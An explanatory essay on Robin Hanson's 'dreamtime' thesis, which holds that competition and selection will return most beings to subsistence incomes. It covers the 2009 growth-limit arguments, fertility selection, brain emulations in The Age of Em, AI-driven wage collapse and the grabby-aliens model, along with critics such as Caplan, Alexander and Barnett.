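# Robin Hanson's "dreamtime": the argument that competition will end abundance

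## The 2009 essays: why Hanson thinks abundance is temporary

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University whose best-known proposal is that governments use prediction markets to help choose policies. In September 2009, he argued in a series of posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the wealth of today's rich countries is a temporary exception in human history. In an essay called "This is the Dream Time", he named this exception the "dreamtime".

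Hanson uses "dreamtime" to mean the present era, in which people are rich enough to live well while holding false beliefs and values that don't help them survive or reproduce. He took the word from Aboriginal Australian mythology because he expects our distant descendants to see us as figures from a time of legend. He still uses the term, and The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with him, covers his view that civilization may be in its "dream time".

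The essay builds on the much older idea of a Malthusian economy, named after the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus. In such an economy, population grows as fast as output allows, so average income stays near subsistence, the income at which a population can just replace itself. Better harvests let more children survive, and the larger population consumes the gain. On the usual account, most of humanity lived like this until about two centuries ago, when output began to grow faster than population. Then came the demographic transition, in which people had fewer children as their nations got richer, and greater wealth no longer led to more people. Hanson accepts that this happened but doubts that it can last, because of selection, the process by which heritable or copied traits that spread faster become more common whether or not anyone wants them to. A desire for large families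 is a clear example of such a trait.

"This is the Dream Time" compares three eras. Our distant ancestors lived in scattered groups, with very little growth or innovation and incomes close to subsistence. Their behaviour was mostly adaptive, meaning that it tended to increase the number of their descendants, copies or imitators. Hanson expects our distant descendants to resemble them in all these respects, except that they will know far more. We live between these two eras, in one connected world economy that grows very fast, and our lives are full of what he calls "consequential delusions: wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values that matter".

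Hanson argues that wealth allows these delusions because rich people "can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs". A farming family with 5% more food than it needs can't give a tenth of its harvest to a useless ritual without putting a child at risk. A family with twenty times what it needs can give away half and still raise as many children as it likes, so selection doesn't eliminate the ritual. "Delusion" is a harsher word than the argument requires, since a love of philosophy or a wish for only one child is non-adaptive but not false. Hanson has since said that the talk of delusions distracted him from a problem he now thinks more important, the drift of whole cultures away from adaptive norms. He also doesn't treat the era as simply a mistake, because our odd beliefs may lead us to do something wonderful or horrible that permanently changes what our descendants can do.

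But Hanson's argument depends on the economic claim that abundance will end. Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's and an early critic, quotes the core of that claim on the blog Econlib (2009). Hanson argues that wages have risen because economies have grown faster than anyone could add well-trained people, and that incomes will fall once the number of such people grows faster than the economy. That could happen because people learn to make new people much faster, for example by copying minds in software, or because economic growth slows. The 2009 argument for the second, slower route has three steps.

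### Growth has to slow

Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, answered Caplan with a calculation, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reproduces. The calculation assumes ten billion people, an average income twenty times subsistence, and a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. In ten thousand years, the economy would double about 667 times, growing by a factor of roughly 10^200. Our solar system has about 10^57 atoms, and the galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light-years, has about 10^70. Multiplying today's 10^10 people by 10^200 and dividing by 10^70 atoms shows that each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

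The result becomes absurd after only about three thousand of the ten thousand years, when every atom in the galaxy would have to provide one present-day person's living. Slower growth doesn't solve the problem. In "This is the Dream Time" Hanson notes that an economy which doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner, and Hanson expects a future jump to a doubling time of a week or two. At fifteen days per doubling, the 667 doublings would take 27 years.

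In *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009), the computer scientist Nick Szabo argues that expansion into space offers limited help, because new territory adds resources only polynomially while economies and populations grow exponentially. He credits this point to the futures researcher Anders Sandberg. A civilization that spreads in every direction at constant speed controls a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time, t³. If matter were evenly spread, its resources would grow at a rate of 3/t, or 3% a year after a century of expansion, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. A population that doubles every century grows at about 0.7% a year, so its growth rate would exceed that of its resources after about 430 years, even if its ships travelled at the speed of light.

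Physicists have calculated similar limits for energy and computing. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Tom Murphy, who found that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would require the Sun's entire output within 1,350 years and the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman put the limit on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, at 600 years for any civilization. These figures are firmer than Hanson's because energy and computation are physical quantities, but they are less relevant to his conclusion, which is about income.

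Caplan addressed that gap directly, writing that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why, if people accept vivid virtual goods in place of real ones, each of us couldn't preside over a simulated utopia, with growth continuing inside it. Several readers replied that simulations run on hardware, so a society eventually has to choose between using computing power for more minds and using it for richer worlds. Tyler Cowen, another economist at George Mason, suggested that Caplan's argument helped Hanson's case, since virtual people might be the easiest thing of all to produce.

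Those replies show that hardware is finite, but not how much value a given amount of hardware can yield. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this point in a comment to Hanson. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. Ord pointed out that even if this is right, and value therefore has a finite bound, nobody knows where that bound lies or how fast it rises with volume. Hanson had once written that he knew of "no law limiting economic value per atom".

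The most careful defence came years later from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had published his own version of the calculation using 2% growth for 8,200 years. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, he grants that nobody would need to fit an economy into an atom. One person having one experience would be enough, if the market valued it at 10^85 dollars, or 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. He reasons that such a price would roughly mean that a risk-neutral person would accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having the experience.

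He also tries building up from below. Suppose the best second of your life were worth a whole year of world output, fill a year with such seconds, and give that year to one person for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% would pass the total in about 9,150 years. (Karnofsky has ten times too many seconds in a year, but at 2% growth a factor of ten is worth only 116 years.)

He concedes that the point was "never meant to be a mathematical proof" and that such growth is possible in theory. I think the first step is best treated as a very strong plausibility argument, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects a two-century-old trend to continue for another hundred centuries. Hanson claimed little more than that. When challenged in 2009, he said he was giving best estimates from current physics and did not claim to be 99.9% sure.

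Better physics would prolong growth by surprisingly little. Szabo speculates that advanced civilizations might store information in photons instead of atoms, at perhaps 10^30 bits per photon. But a factor of 10^30 is only a hundred doublings, or 1,500 years at today's growth rate. Szabo himself concludes that Malthus "will still eventually catch up" so long as Darwinian competition in reproduction remains.

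### Some people will go on having large families

Slow economic growth doesn't make people poor if population grows even more slowly, as it now does in rich countries. Hanson replies that some groups grow much faster than the people around them. In "This is the Dream Time" he cites the Hmong, Mormons and his standard example, the Hutterites, a communal Anabaptist farming people of the North American plains. In a passage that Caplan quotes in a second post on Econlib, Hanson expects that if enough people remain free to choose their fertility, a good part of the population will in time have "an heritable inclination to double their population at least every century". Doubling every century is a modest rate, which takes about two and a half surviving children per couple with thirty-year generations.

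Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a community that doubles every fifty years, while everyone else just replaces themselves. After 500 years, the community will have doubled ten times, making it 1,024 times larger and about equal in size to the rest of humanity.

If a quarter of the community's children leave and adopt the majority's habits, the community grows by half every fifty years instead of doubling, and needs about 850 years to reach the size of the original majority. By then the leavers and their descendants are just as numerous, so the community makes up a third of the total. If half the children leave, the community never grows. Leavers probably abandon a religious rule about family size, but they carry a genetic disposition toward large families into the majority, where it can keep spreading. If parents pass on neither the rule nor the disposition, large families have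 no lasting effect, because each generation starts again from the average.

The Amish, for one, do better than the leaky version of my example. Most people raised Amish stay Amish, and their numbers double about every 22 years, according to a reader of Hanson's blog. But they are growing inside a much larger and richer society. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an essay about the political scientist Eric Kaufmann's book on religion and fertility, cites the writer Anatoly Karlin, who thinks it is mathematically inevitable that selection will bring back high fertility. Whether it is inevitable depends on how much of the inclination to have many children passes from parents to children.

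Hanson himself has come to doubt the timing. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* he contrasts two papers. A 2019 paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior* assumes that world fertility soon stops falling, near replacement level, and that it has a heritability of 0.3, meaning roughly that children inherit three tenths of their parents' departure from the average. Under these assumptions, fertility starts to rise around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without inheritance. According to a 2022 paper in *Demography*, however, the cultural decline in fertility may continue, and transmission from parents to children may be too weak to offset it.

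Hanson is suspicious of the claim that selection is about to reverse falling fertility, since it failed to do so in the ancient empires and in the last few centuries, but he allows that it might. The timing hardly matters to the dreamtime argument. Over a hundred thousand years, selection would reverse the decline even if fertility were only weakly inherited, provided nothing continually counteracted selection.

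Culture might keep birth rates low, though, because it changes faster than genes and could keep inventing reasons to have fewer children before genes can adapt. Szabo raises this possibility and offers two rebuttals. Cultural units are also Darwinian competitors, and future computerized minds might evolve as fast as culture does. I don't find the first rebuttal decisive, because ideas competing for human attention may fill every available mind and still leave humans few and rich.

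Wei Dai, in *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, put that thought on a list of six ways out, posted on the forum LessWrong in reply to Hanson's series:

- A world government limits births everywhere.
- Strong defences let nations, or even families, limit their own numbers and keep everyone else out.
- Nations that spend too much on raising people and too little on building machines lose power to those with a better mix.
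- Growth turns out to have no limit after all.
- Ideas that divert people from parenthood keep the upper hand over genes.
- War, disease or disaster keeps numbers down.

Hanson replied in the comments, asking why having children couldn't be a good way to spread ideas. He accepted that well-defended nations might stay rich, but said this would not keep the world's median income high. His forecast is mostly about the typical person, so it would still fit a world in which one person held half of all income and everyone else lived at subsistence, even though the average income would be comfortable. When asked why he had picked the median, Hanson said that theory predicts medians more clearly than means.

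Hanson responded to Wei Dai's point about machines by telling him to learn more growth theory, which hardly answers it. Wei Dai's fuller argument is that once every resource has an owner, and military strength requires a lot of capital per person, a state that lets its population grow becomes weaker. Its rulers therefore have a reason to restrain births, and in peacetime the capital can produce consumer goods. Nobody knows whether war will require that much capital per person, but the scenario could happen without a world government.

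Hanson had already made an exception for world government, writing that fast-growing groups outrun the economy "unless strong central controls prevent it". One commenter on Wei Dai's post compared such controls to those in the human body. Cells could divide until they ran out of food, but chemical signals stop them, and the immune system destroys most of the mutants that no longer respond to those signals. The comparison is encouraging up to a point. Bodies do get cancer, and immune systems evolved because bodies without them left fewer descendants, whereas humanity has no population of rival humanities to select from.

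### Income per person falls towards subsistence

Income per person grows at the rate of output minus the rate of population. If population doubles every century and output doubles every two centuries, income per person halves every two hundred years. An average income of twenty times subsistence would then fall to subsistence in under nine hundred years. The median person, whom Hanson placed at about five times subsistence in 2009, would reach it in under five hundred. Subsistence is the only floor, because, as he puts it, "we can't have kids if we can't afford them". The supply of atoms also limits the number of people, so population growth has to end too. Hanson claims it will end because of poverty rather than by choice.

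I think the historical record supports a loose version of this premise, in which population tends to absorb gains over many generations, but gives much less support to the picture of people who always live at the edge of hunger. In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, a sceptic remarked that we have little evidence that most past societies lived close to the limit. Hanson answered that income per person barely grew for a million years, as the Malthusian theory predicts. That is weak evidence, since anything else that held back technology would have produced the same result. Medieval Europe offers some support for both sides. On one commenter's reading, it followed the textbook Malthusian pattern: firmer law made more land safe to farm, people had more children, and by 1350 the continent had run out of food. But the same commenter noted that Tuscany's population did not regain its 1350 peak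 until 1850, which is a very long time if food was the only limit. Wars, plagues and changes of climate can evidently keep numbers down for longer than the simple model predicts.

In his second Econlib post, Caplan accepts the conclusion for flesh-and-blood lives but argues that it is less troubling than it sounds. He notes that population and income have so far risen together, and that "it has to stop sometime" was just as true when there were ten thousand humans. Families who dislike the trend can have fewer children and put the savings into a trust that holds land and capital, which gain value as population grows. Their descendants will be outnumbered but needn't die out. One reader called this a libertarian fantasy, arguing that a poor majority would sooner or later vote to share the wealth.

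In Hanson's end state, people live at "subsistence" in the sense that the average person can afford to raise two children and no more. Children are expensive by then, but art, science, entertainment and virtual worlds may cost next to nothing, so anyone willing to forgo one child "could consume a massive bundle of fun stuff instead". On this view, our descendants live at subsistence because they care much more about children than we do, not because they are slaving to feed hungry mouths.

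The atoms argument limits how many bodies the galaxy can feed, but that doesn't limit how much each one can enjoy. If value per atom really has a great deal of room to grow, life at subsistence could be pleasant by our standards. But selection works on the choice Caplan describes. People who take the bundle leave fewer descendants than people who take the child, so after enough generations most people won't much want the bundle. Caplan more or less says this himself, and he and Hanson largely agree about what the typical descendant will do. Caplan adds that Hanson, who as he understands it cares about total welfare and not welfare per head, would deny being a doom-sayer at all.

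## The Age of Em: wages and selection when minds can be copied

Selection through fertility takes centuries or more, because people need decades to grow up and children only partly resemble their parents. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), written fifteen years before the dreamtime essays, describes a technology that would remove both causes of delay. It imagines that engineers learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, before anyone understands how the whole brain works. They could then scan a particular person's brain and run the model on a computer, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works. The model would act as that person would.

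Hanson expanded the idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), and named such a brain emulation an "em". In the introduction, he calls our own age a "dreamtime" of maladaptive behaviour and asks how soon our descendants will leave it. He guesses that ems will arrive within roughly a century and expects them to take most of the economy out of the dreamtime within a year or two.

### What Hanson assumes

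Hanson assumes that ems are cheap enough to displace humans in most jobs, and that an em which runs twice as fast costs about twice as much to run. Anyone with the hardware can copy an em, pause it, erase it or change its speed. But brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can merge two ems or redesign one beyond a limited set of tweaks. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson presents this poor understanding of brains as a simplifying assumption, along with strong competition and light regulation, which he takes from standard supply and demand analysis. He is describing what would happen if people did the least to avoid it, not predicting that governments will leave ems alone.

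He also assumes that ems arrive while other artificial intelligence is less than halfway to human ability, which is more a forecast than a simplification. Experienced AI researchers had told him informally that their fields had come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, which implies another two to four centuries. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, objected that Hanson ignored published surveys in which researchers expected human-level AI within fifty years, yet relied on the hopes of a few futurists for brain scanning. Alexander was right about this, and the progress of AI since 2016 has made it look unlikely that ems will arrive first.

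### Why an em's wage falls to the cost of its hardware

The 1994 essay has the clearest derivation. Hanson imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't much care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough, after repaying a loan for its hardware, to live a life she considers worth living. While wages stay above that threshold, she and her copies can keep accepting such offers, and each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers the wage.

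Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hardware, power and cooling for one em cost $10,000 a year, and that 1,000 contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year each. A new copy then brings in $90,000 a year more than it costs, which it can share with its lender. If the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples, copying stays profitable until there are 100,000 lawyers earning $10,000 each. Their total pay has then risen from $100 million to $1 billion, even though the wage has fallen by 90%.

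A lawyer can't protect her wage by refusing to be copied, because copies of someone more willing will take the work. Hanson's argument therefore requires only a few ems who are willing to be copied, as long as there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages up. He repeats both conditions in a passage of the book that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Hanson accepts that a worldwide limit on copying would break the argument, but thinks that such a limit would need strong surveillance, and that a ban without global agreement would only move the copying to another country.

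One of Caplan's readers on Econlib asked why anybody would want so many ems, since copying isn't a by-product of pleasure, as children can be. In the contract lawyer example, a lender makes each copy for the profit on that copy, so there can be many ems without anybody wanting a large population.

How much time ems have for rest and leisure depends on how close their wages are to the cost of hardware. Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of that cost once a thousand humans have been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks exist. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether "near subsistence" means 50% above it or 1%. An em that earns four times its running cost while working can pay for three hours of rest or leisure per hour worked. At 1% above cost, it can pay for 36 seconds. Hanson's other figures suggest something in between, since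 an em that works twelve hours in twenty-four must earn at least twice its running cost while it works.

### Why this could take years instead of centuries

A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, but a copied lawyer can start work at once. The number of ems can therefore grow as fast as factories make hardware and lenders finance it. If the lawyers in the example doubled every month, their wage would reach the floor in under seven months.

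Hanson puts the doubling time of the em economy at about a month in the *Introduction* and at a few weeks elsewhere. He gives two reasons for expecting such fast growth. First, today's machine shops need about one to three months to make machines equal in mass and value to their own. Second, he estimates that the world economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. The shift to farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times, and the shift to industry about 67 times. A third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a forecast, but the machine-shop estimate doesn't depend on them.

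Caplan called the prediction that an em economy would double every month Hanson's "single craziest claim" and gave it a one-in-a-million chance, even if ems do arrive. He thought something as simple as zoning could slow such growth before any shortage of natural resources did. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation able to dominate the world by removing the obstacles would have every reason to remove them. Caplan answered that doubling every month requires overcoming bottlenecks faster and faster, which is much harder than overcoming some.

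The wage result holds whoever is right, as long as ems multiply faster than the demand for their work. If hardware factories took five years to double the number of lawyers, wages in the example would still reach the floor in 33 years, well within a human lifetime.

### Whose habits spread

Few people today would work for subsistence wages, so if values stayed fixed, wages would remain well above that level. Hanson argued in 1994 that values would change, because each round of copying favours "capable people willing to work for low wages". The fertility argument was uncertain partly because children inherit so little of their parents' wish for children. A copy starts with all of the original's values, so almost all of selection's effect carries over to the next generation. Lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, because they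 would be the most likely to repay.

Ems who copy themselves just because they like company would become numerous for a while and then run short of money. Over the long term, Hanson expects selection to favour ems who get the highest return on everything they invest in, including new skills and leisure. A wish for children becomes a handicap, because raising a child is slower and more expensive than copying an adult. In Hanson's 2009 essays, a strong desire for children was the main example of a trait that would spread, so which traits are adaptive depends on how minds reproduce.

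In the book, competition leaves most ems as copies of the thousand humans best suited to em jobs, or about one in eight million people now living. This figure is rough, since Hanson said "a few hundred" in his talk and in 1994 imagined that the first few dozen people copied might fill almost every job. He describes the winners as workaholics with the ability of Olympic medallists or heads of state. They work half or more of their waking hours, perhaps twelve hours a day, and most are at their peak age, with between 50 years and a few centuries of experience. A typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so an era of one or two calendar years feels to it like millennia.

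Most ems at any moment are "spurs", copies that split off to do a task lasting an hour or a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, because employers needn't pay for their rest. Hanson expects ems to regard a spur's end as something they won't remember rather than as a death, and compares it to taking a drug at a party and forgetting the evening. He claims that ems with this attitude will get more work, not that the attitude is philosophically correct.

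### Humans without wages

Biological humans can't compete with workers who accept such pay, so in Hanson's scenario they all retire at once. They could still have income from investments, because humans start out owning all the capital. If returns keep pace with an economy that doubles every month, $10,000 becomes about $41 million in a year. Alexander pictures these retirees as a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" who could spend on a cheeseburger what would keep thousands of ems in luxury for life. They could keep whatever beliefs and values they liked, so the dreamtime would continue for them even as it ended in the rest of the economy. But Hanson warned in 1994 that people who don't copy themselves should expect their descendants to hold a shrinking share of wealth and population.

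Hanson says in his talk that people who own nothing but their ability to work will starve unless they have arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. He expects that some places will do this and others won't. In 1994 he suggested taxing uploads, his term then for ems, and paying the proceeds to the losers, though he noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

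The owners also depend on much faster and far more numerous workers to respect their property. Hanson has some hope that they would, because both groups would rely on the same laws and financial institutions. Younger workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because an attack on one group's property would threaten everyone else's. Rich ems and slow em retirees would share humans' interest in secure property.

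Caplan replied that if each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per calendar year is around 40%, because ems live through so many generations in that time. His figure implies about a hundred generations a year. At the book's typical speed, ems would go through forty 25-year generations in a year, making the chance 18%, still a very high risk for one year of retirement. Hanson answered that Caplan was reading him as offering more reassurance than he could, and that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry".

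Another reason for concern is Hanson's observation in the 1994 essay that violence is more common between groups that live apart. He advised integrating uploads into ordinary society as fully as possible. In the book, however, humans live far from the em cities and think a thousand times more slowly than the typical em. In a 2016 list of criticisms on Econlib, Caplan predicted that within a few generations ems would form a separate identity and social network, which could lead to genocidal conflict. To offset that separation, Hanson has only the banks and courts that humans and ems would share.

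### Whether a poor em has a good life

Hanson ends his summary of the book with "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." An em at subsistence doesn't go hungry, fall ill or live in squalor. Beautiful virtual surroundings cost very little compared with running a mind. Most ems remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for, and they come from people who love their work. They may also remember much more leisure than the average em gets. In his talk, Hanson describes a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour working days. Each day a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job and only one continued to the next day, so work took up over 99% of the copies' combined time.

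Caplan says that if ems are conscious, which he doubts, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish", mainly because an owner could drive them with threats of pain or death. Hanson hadn't ruled out slavery, but he thought it would be uncommon, because an owner who must pay for hardware anyway saves little by not paying a subsistence wage. He also argued that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that nobody gets good creative work out of such people by torturing them. Caplan countered with Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well in fear of their lives. He added that employers would know very accurately what a copy of a familiar worker can do, which would make it easier to target threats. Hanson's point about wages shows that owning an em saves little money, but slavery could still be profitable if terror made the em produce more,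 since the owner would keep the difference.

Alexander accepts that ems might be happy but still objects to the em future. He writes that *Brave New World* also has ample food and full employment, and that people may defend values they know to be provincial against a future that discards them. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson had already allowed that readers who want to stay true to their values may be right to reject the em future, but he asked them to look at it first through the eyes of its typical residents.

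But selection would also shape those residents' opinions. In his 1994 essay, Hanson claims only that ems would value life "even when life is hard", and a mind can cling to life or work without complaint while enjoying very little. He bases the stronger claim, that ems love their jobs, on what successful people are like now. Alexander doubts that ems would stay like those people, because employers could use the tweaks that Hanson allows. They might keep workers on a simulated stimulant so that their attention never wandered, or control the reward centres of their brains. Alexander sees little difference between a world of such workers and an economy with nobody in it, a possibility that Bostrom had raised in 2004.

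### The same argument without emulations

Hanson says in his talk that wages would fall in the same way if factories could cheaply make any robot that can do what people do. He applies this to present-day AI in *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post. Once AIs can replace almost all human labour, he writes, human wages should fall to "AI subsistence levels", well below what a human needs to live. He advises people to insure themselves against suddenly losing their jobs. One reader replied that nobody sells such insurance, and another expected a revolution long before wages fell that far. Hanson answered that storming the Bastille would lower wages further.

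Matthew Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, uses a standard economic model in which output is Y = A·L^a·K^b. Here L is labour, K is capital, A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls when labour grows and everything else stays the same. Artificial general intelligence, which Barnett defines as technology that can substitute for people in every labour task, amounts to a huge increase in L. With illustrative values of 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, a hundred times more labour cuts the wage to about 16% of its old level.

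Barnett regards that version as misleading, because AIs would also build more capital and improve technology. If capital grew a hundredfold too, the wage in the example would return to where it started. His long-run argument therefore depends on land, energy and other inputs that investment can't increase. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.1, so that a and b add up to 0.9. A thousandfold increase in both labour and capital then halves the wage, unless technology improves enough to make up for it. Barnett thinks technology might do so for many years, but not forever, because productivity would reach the kind of physical limit Hanson described in 2009.

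In a purely human economy, subsistence is the floor for wages. AIs remove that floor if they can do the same work on less energy than a human body needs. Barnett accepts the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage at something, meaning work where they give up less than an AI would by doing it. But he says comparative advantage guarantees only that trade helps both sides, and the resulting wage may not buy enough food. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. These odds are his guesses and don't come from the model. Like Hanson, he distinguishes wages from welfare, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity.

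Much depends on whether AI takes over every task. Alex Tabarrok's *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) discusses an extreme scenario from the AI company Anthropic in which AI takes on many tasks by 2030. Labour's share of output drops from 60% to 45.2%, but output is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, so total labour income hardly changes. This isn't evidence against Barnett, whose argument starts from the point where AI can do every task.

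Human wages could therefore collapse without emulations, but emulations matter for the rest of Hanson's picture. An em is a copied person, so an economy full of cheap ems is full of poor people whose values selection has shaped. An AI that costs little to run is poor in that sense only if it has a life that can go well or badly, and Hanson says in the same post that we have almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. He still expects selection among AIs to affect human culture. He argues that love, friendship, parenting and government have stayed fairly free of competitive pressure because we spent our growing wealth on keeping them that way, and that competition from AIs that work for subsistence wages could end that freedom sooner.

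## Grabby aliens: competition for space

Hanson accepts that a worldwide limit on copying would keep em wages up if somebody could enforce it. Enforcement gets much harder once people live around other stars, because orders from home take years or centuries to arrive. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) asks which colonists would lead an expansion that nobody controls.

### The race at the frontier

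In Hanson's model, a ship (a "seed") lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and starts a colony. The colony grows and then launches its own seeds, most of which don't survive the trip. Hanson assumes that colonists vary in what they want, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to land gets it.

Suppose one seed in a hundred survives the journey. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds has ten successors. One that launches as soon as it can make 100 has only one successor, but that successor arrives earlier and takes the star. As long as colonies at the front average more than one successor, some of them can pull ahead by launching sooner with fewer seeds. This stops when the average falls to one, because a line with fewer successors dies out. Hanson therefore concludes that, on average, only one of the seeds a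 frontier colony launches founds a new colony.

This is subsistence in the original sense, since the frontier population can only just replace itself. A colony that kept half its resources for comfort or art could launch only half as many seeds, and would average half a successor colony. After ten generations, a thousand colonies like this would have about one descendant left at the front. Hanson told David Wright, in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens* (2022), that the losers of a car race can be all sorts of people, but the winners must have done whatever it takes to win.

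The frontier leaves some resources behind, though. Hanson compares it to a wildfire that turns "most easy kindling into a residue of charcoal and ash" but leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry take the resources that support fast growth and ignore projects with slow returns, such as collecting most of a star's light. Slower colonists with other values could live on what remains. A second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would cover less than half the volume.

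Most of the colonized volume eventually lies far behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more for the dreamtime than the race at the frontier. Hanson expects stragglers to rush after the frontier instead of building lasting civilizations, provided they keep their ancestors' values. He says he has not properly modelled the slower waves or how those values might drift.

His result also depends on there being many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts on them many times. A civilization that launched its ships directly at very distant targets would need only a few generations, and its founders' values would be more likely to survive.

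### Hard steps and the early arrival of humans

Hanson used the wildfire to explain how a galaxy could look empty after colonists had passed through it. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) instead assumes that expanding civilizations visibly change the space they occupy. It calls such civilizations "grabby" if they also expand quickly and last.

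Their model has three parameters. Every grabby civilization expands at the same speed, s, while the power n and the constant k determine when such civilizations appear. The chance that a region the size of a galaxy has produced one by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)^n, unless another civilization has already taken the region. A larger k makes grabby civilizations rarer, and a larger n bunches their arrivals closer together in time.

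The power law comes from the physicist Brandon Carter, who proposed in 1983 that life had to pass through one or more "hard steps" to reach our level. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time". If a step takes a hundred billion years on average, a planet that stays habitable for five billion has about a 5% chance of completing it, and doubling the time roughly doubles the chance. With two such steps in a row, the chance grows as the square of the time, and with n steps it grows as t^n. With a power of 6, of the planets that complete every step in the available time, only one in a million will do so in the first tenth of it.

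Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, each unlikely within a lifetime, and the timing of cancers follows the power law the model predicts.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. If a planet completes all its hard steps before it stops being habitable, each step and the time left over have the same average length, however difficult each step was. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total. Roughly 1.1 billion of those years remain, which suggests about four steps, but life appeared within about the first 0.4 billion, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Two intervals from a single planet can't narrow the estimate much, so they treat 3 to 12 as plausible and use 6 as a cautious middle value for the model's power.

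A power that high makes humanity look early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long, and a planet that stays habitable ten times longer has a million times the chance of completing six steps. Most civilizations should therefore arise around small, long-lived stars in the distant future. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1% of civilizations.

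The puzzle is milder if small stars are poor hosts for life, for instance because of their flares. With six steps and no planet habitable for more than ten billion years, humanity would still be in the earliest 10.6%, which is not a great coincidence. Hanson and colleagues reply that such hazards rule out Earth's path to intelligence but not necessarily others. Life on an ocean world would escape most of them.

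In 2021, Hanson and his coauthors knew of no published criticism of the basic idea that some hard steps occurred. Mills, Macalady and colleagues have since published one, *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024). They examine five popular candidates for hard steps: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three, much as the hard-steps model predicts.

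But an evolutionary step can also come late because the planet's surface couldn't support it earlier. If that was true of complex cells and animals, geological change would explain their timing, and their evolution need not have been improbable. Mills and colleagues propose this as a testable alternative to Carter's argument and don't claim to have refuted it.

If they are right, the power could be much lower, and humanity's earliness would be much less puzzling. But the absence of aliens would then be harder to explain. If intelligent life evolves on a roughly fixed schedule, older planets should have produced it long ago, unless very few of them go through Earth's sequence of environments.

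### The deadline

Hanson and colleagues solve the puzzle by dropping the assumption that one civilization's arrival has no effect on later ones. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, by cosmic standards, they set a deadline for others, because no civilization can arise independently on a planet that another already controls. We looked early compared with civilizations that might arise on long-lived planets in the distant future. The deadline would rule those out, and our date would be unremarkable among the civilizations that arise before it.

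They estimate k by assuming that our date is equally likely to fall at any percentile among the dates when grabby civilizations begin. They argue that this works even if our descendants never expand, just as you can judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, even if you never jump.

Hanson and colleagues estimate the expansion speed s from the fact that we see no alien civilizations in the sky. If a civilization starts a billion light years away, its light takes a billion years to reach us, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, its frontier takes ten billion years, so we could see it for nine billion years before it arrives. At nine tenths of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years. Seeing nothing is therefore much less surprising if grabby civilizations are fast, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that such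 civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

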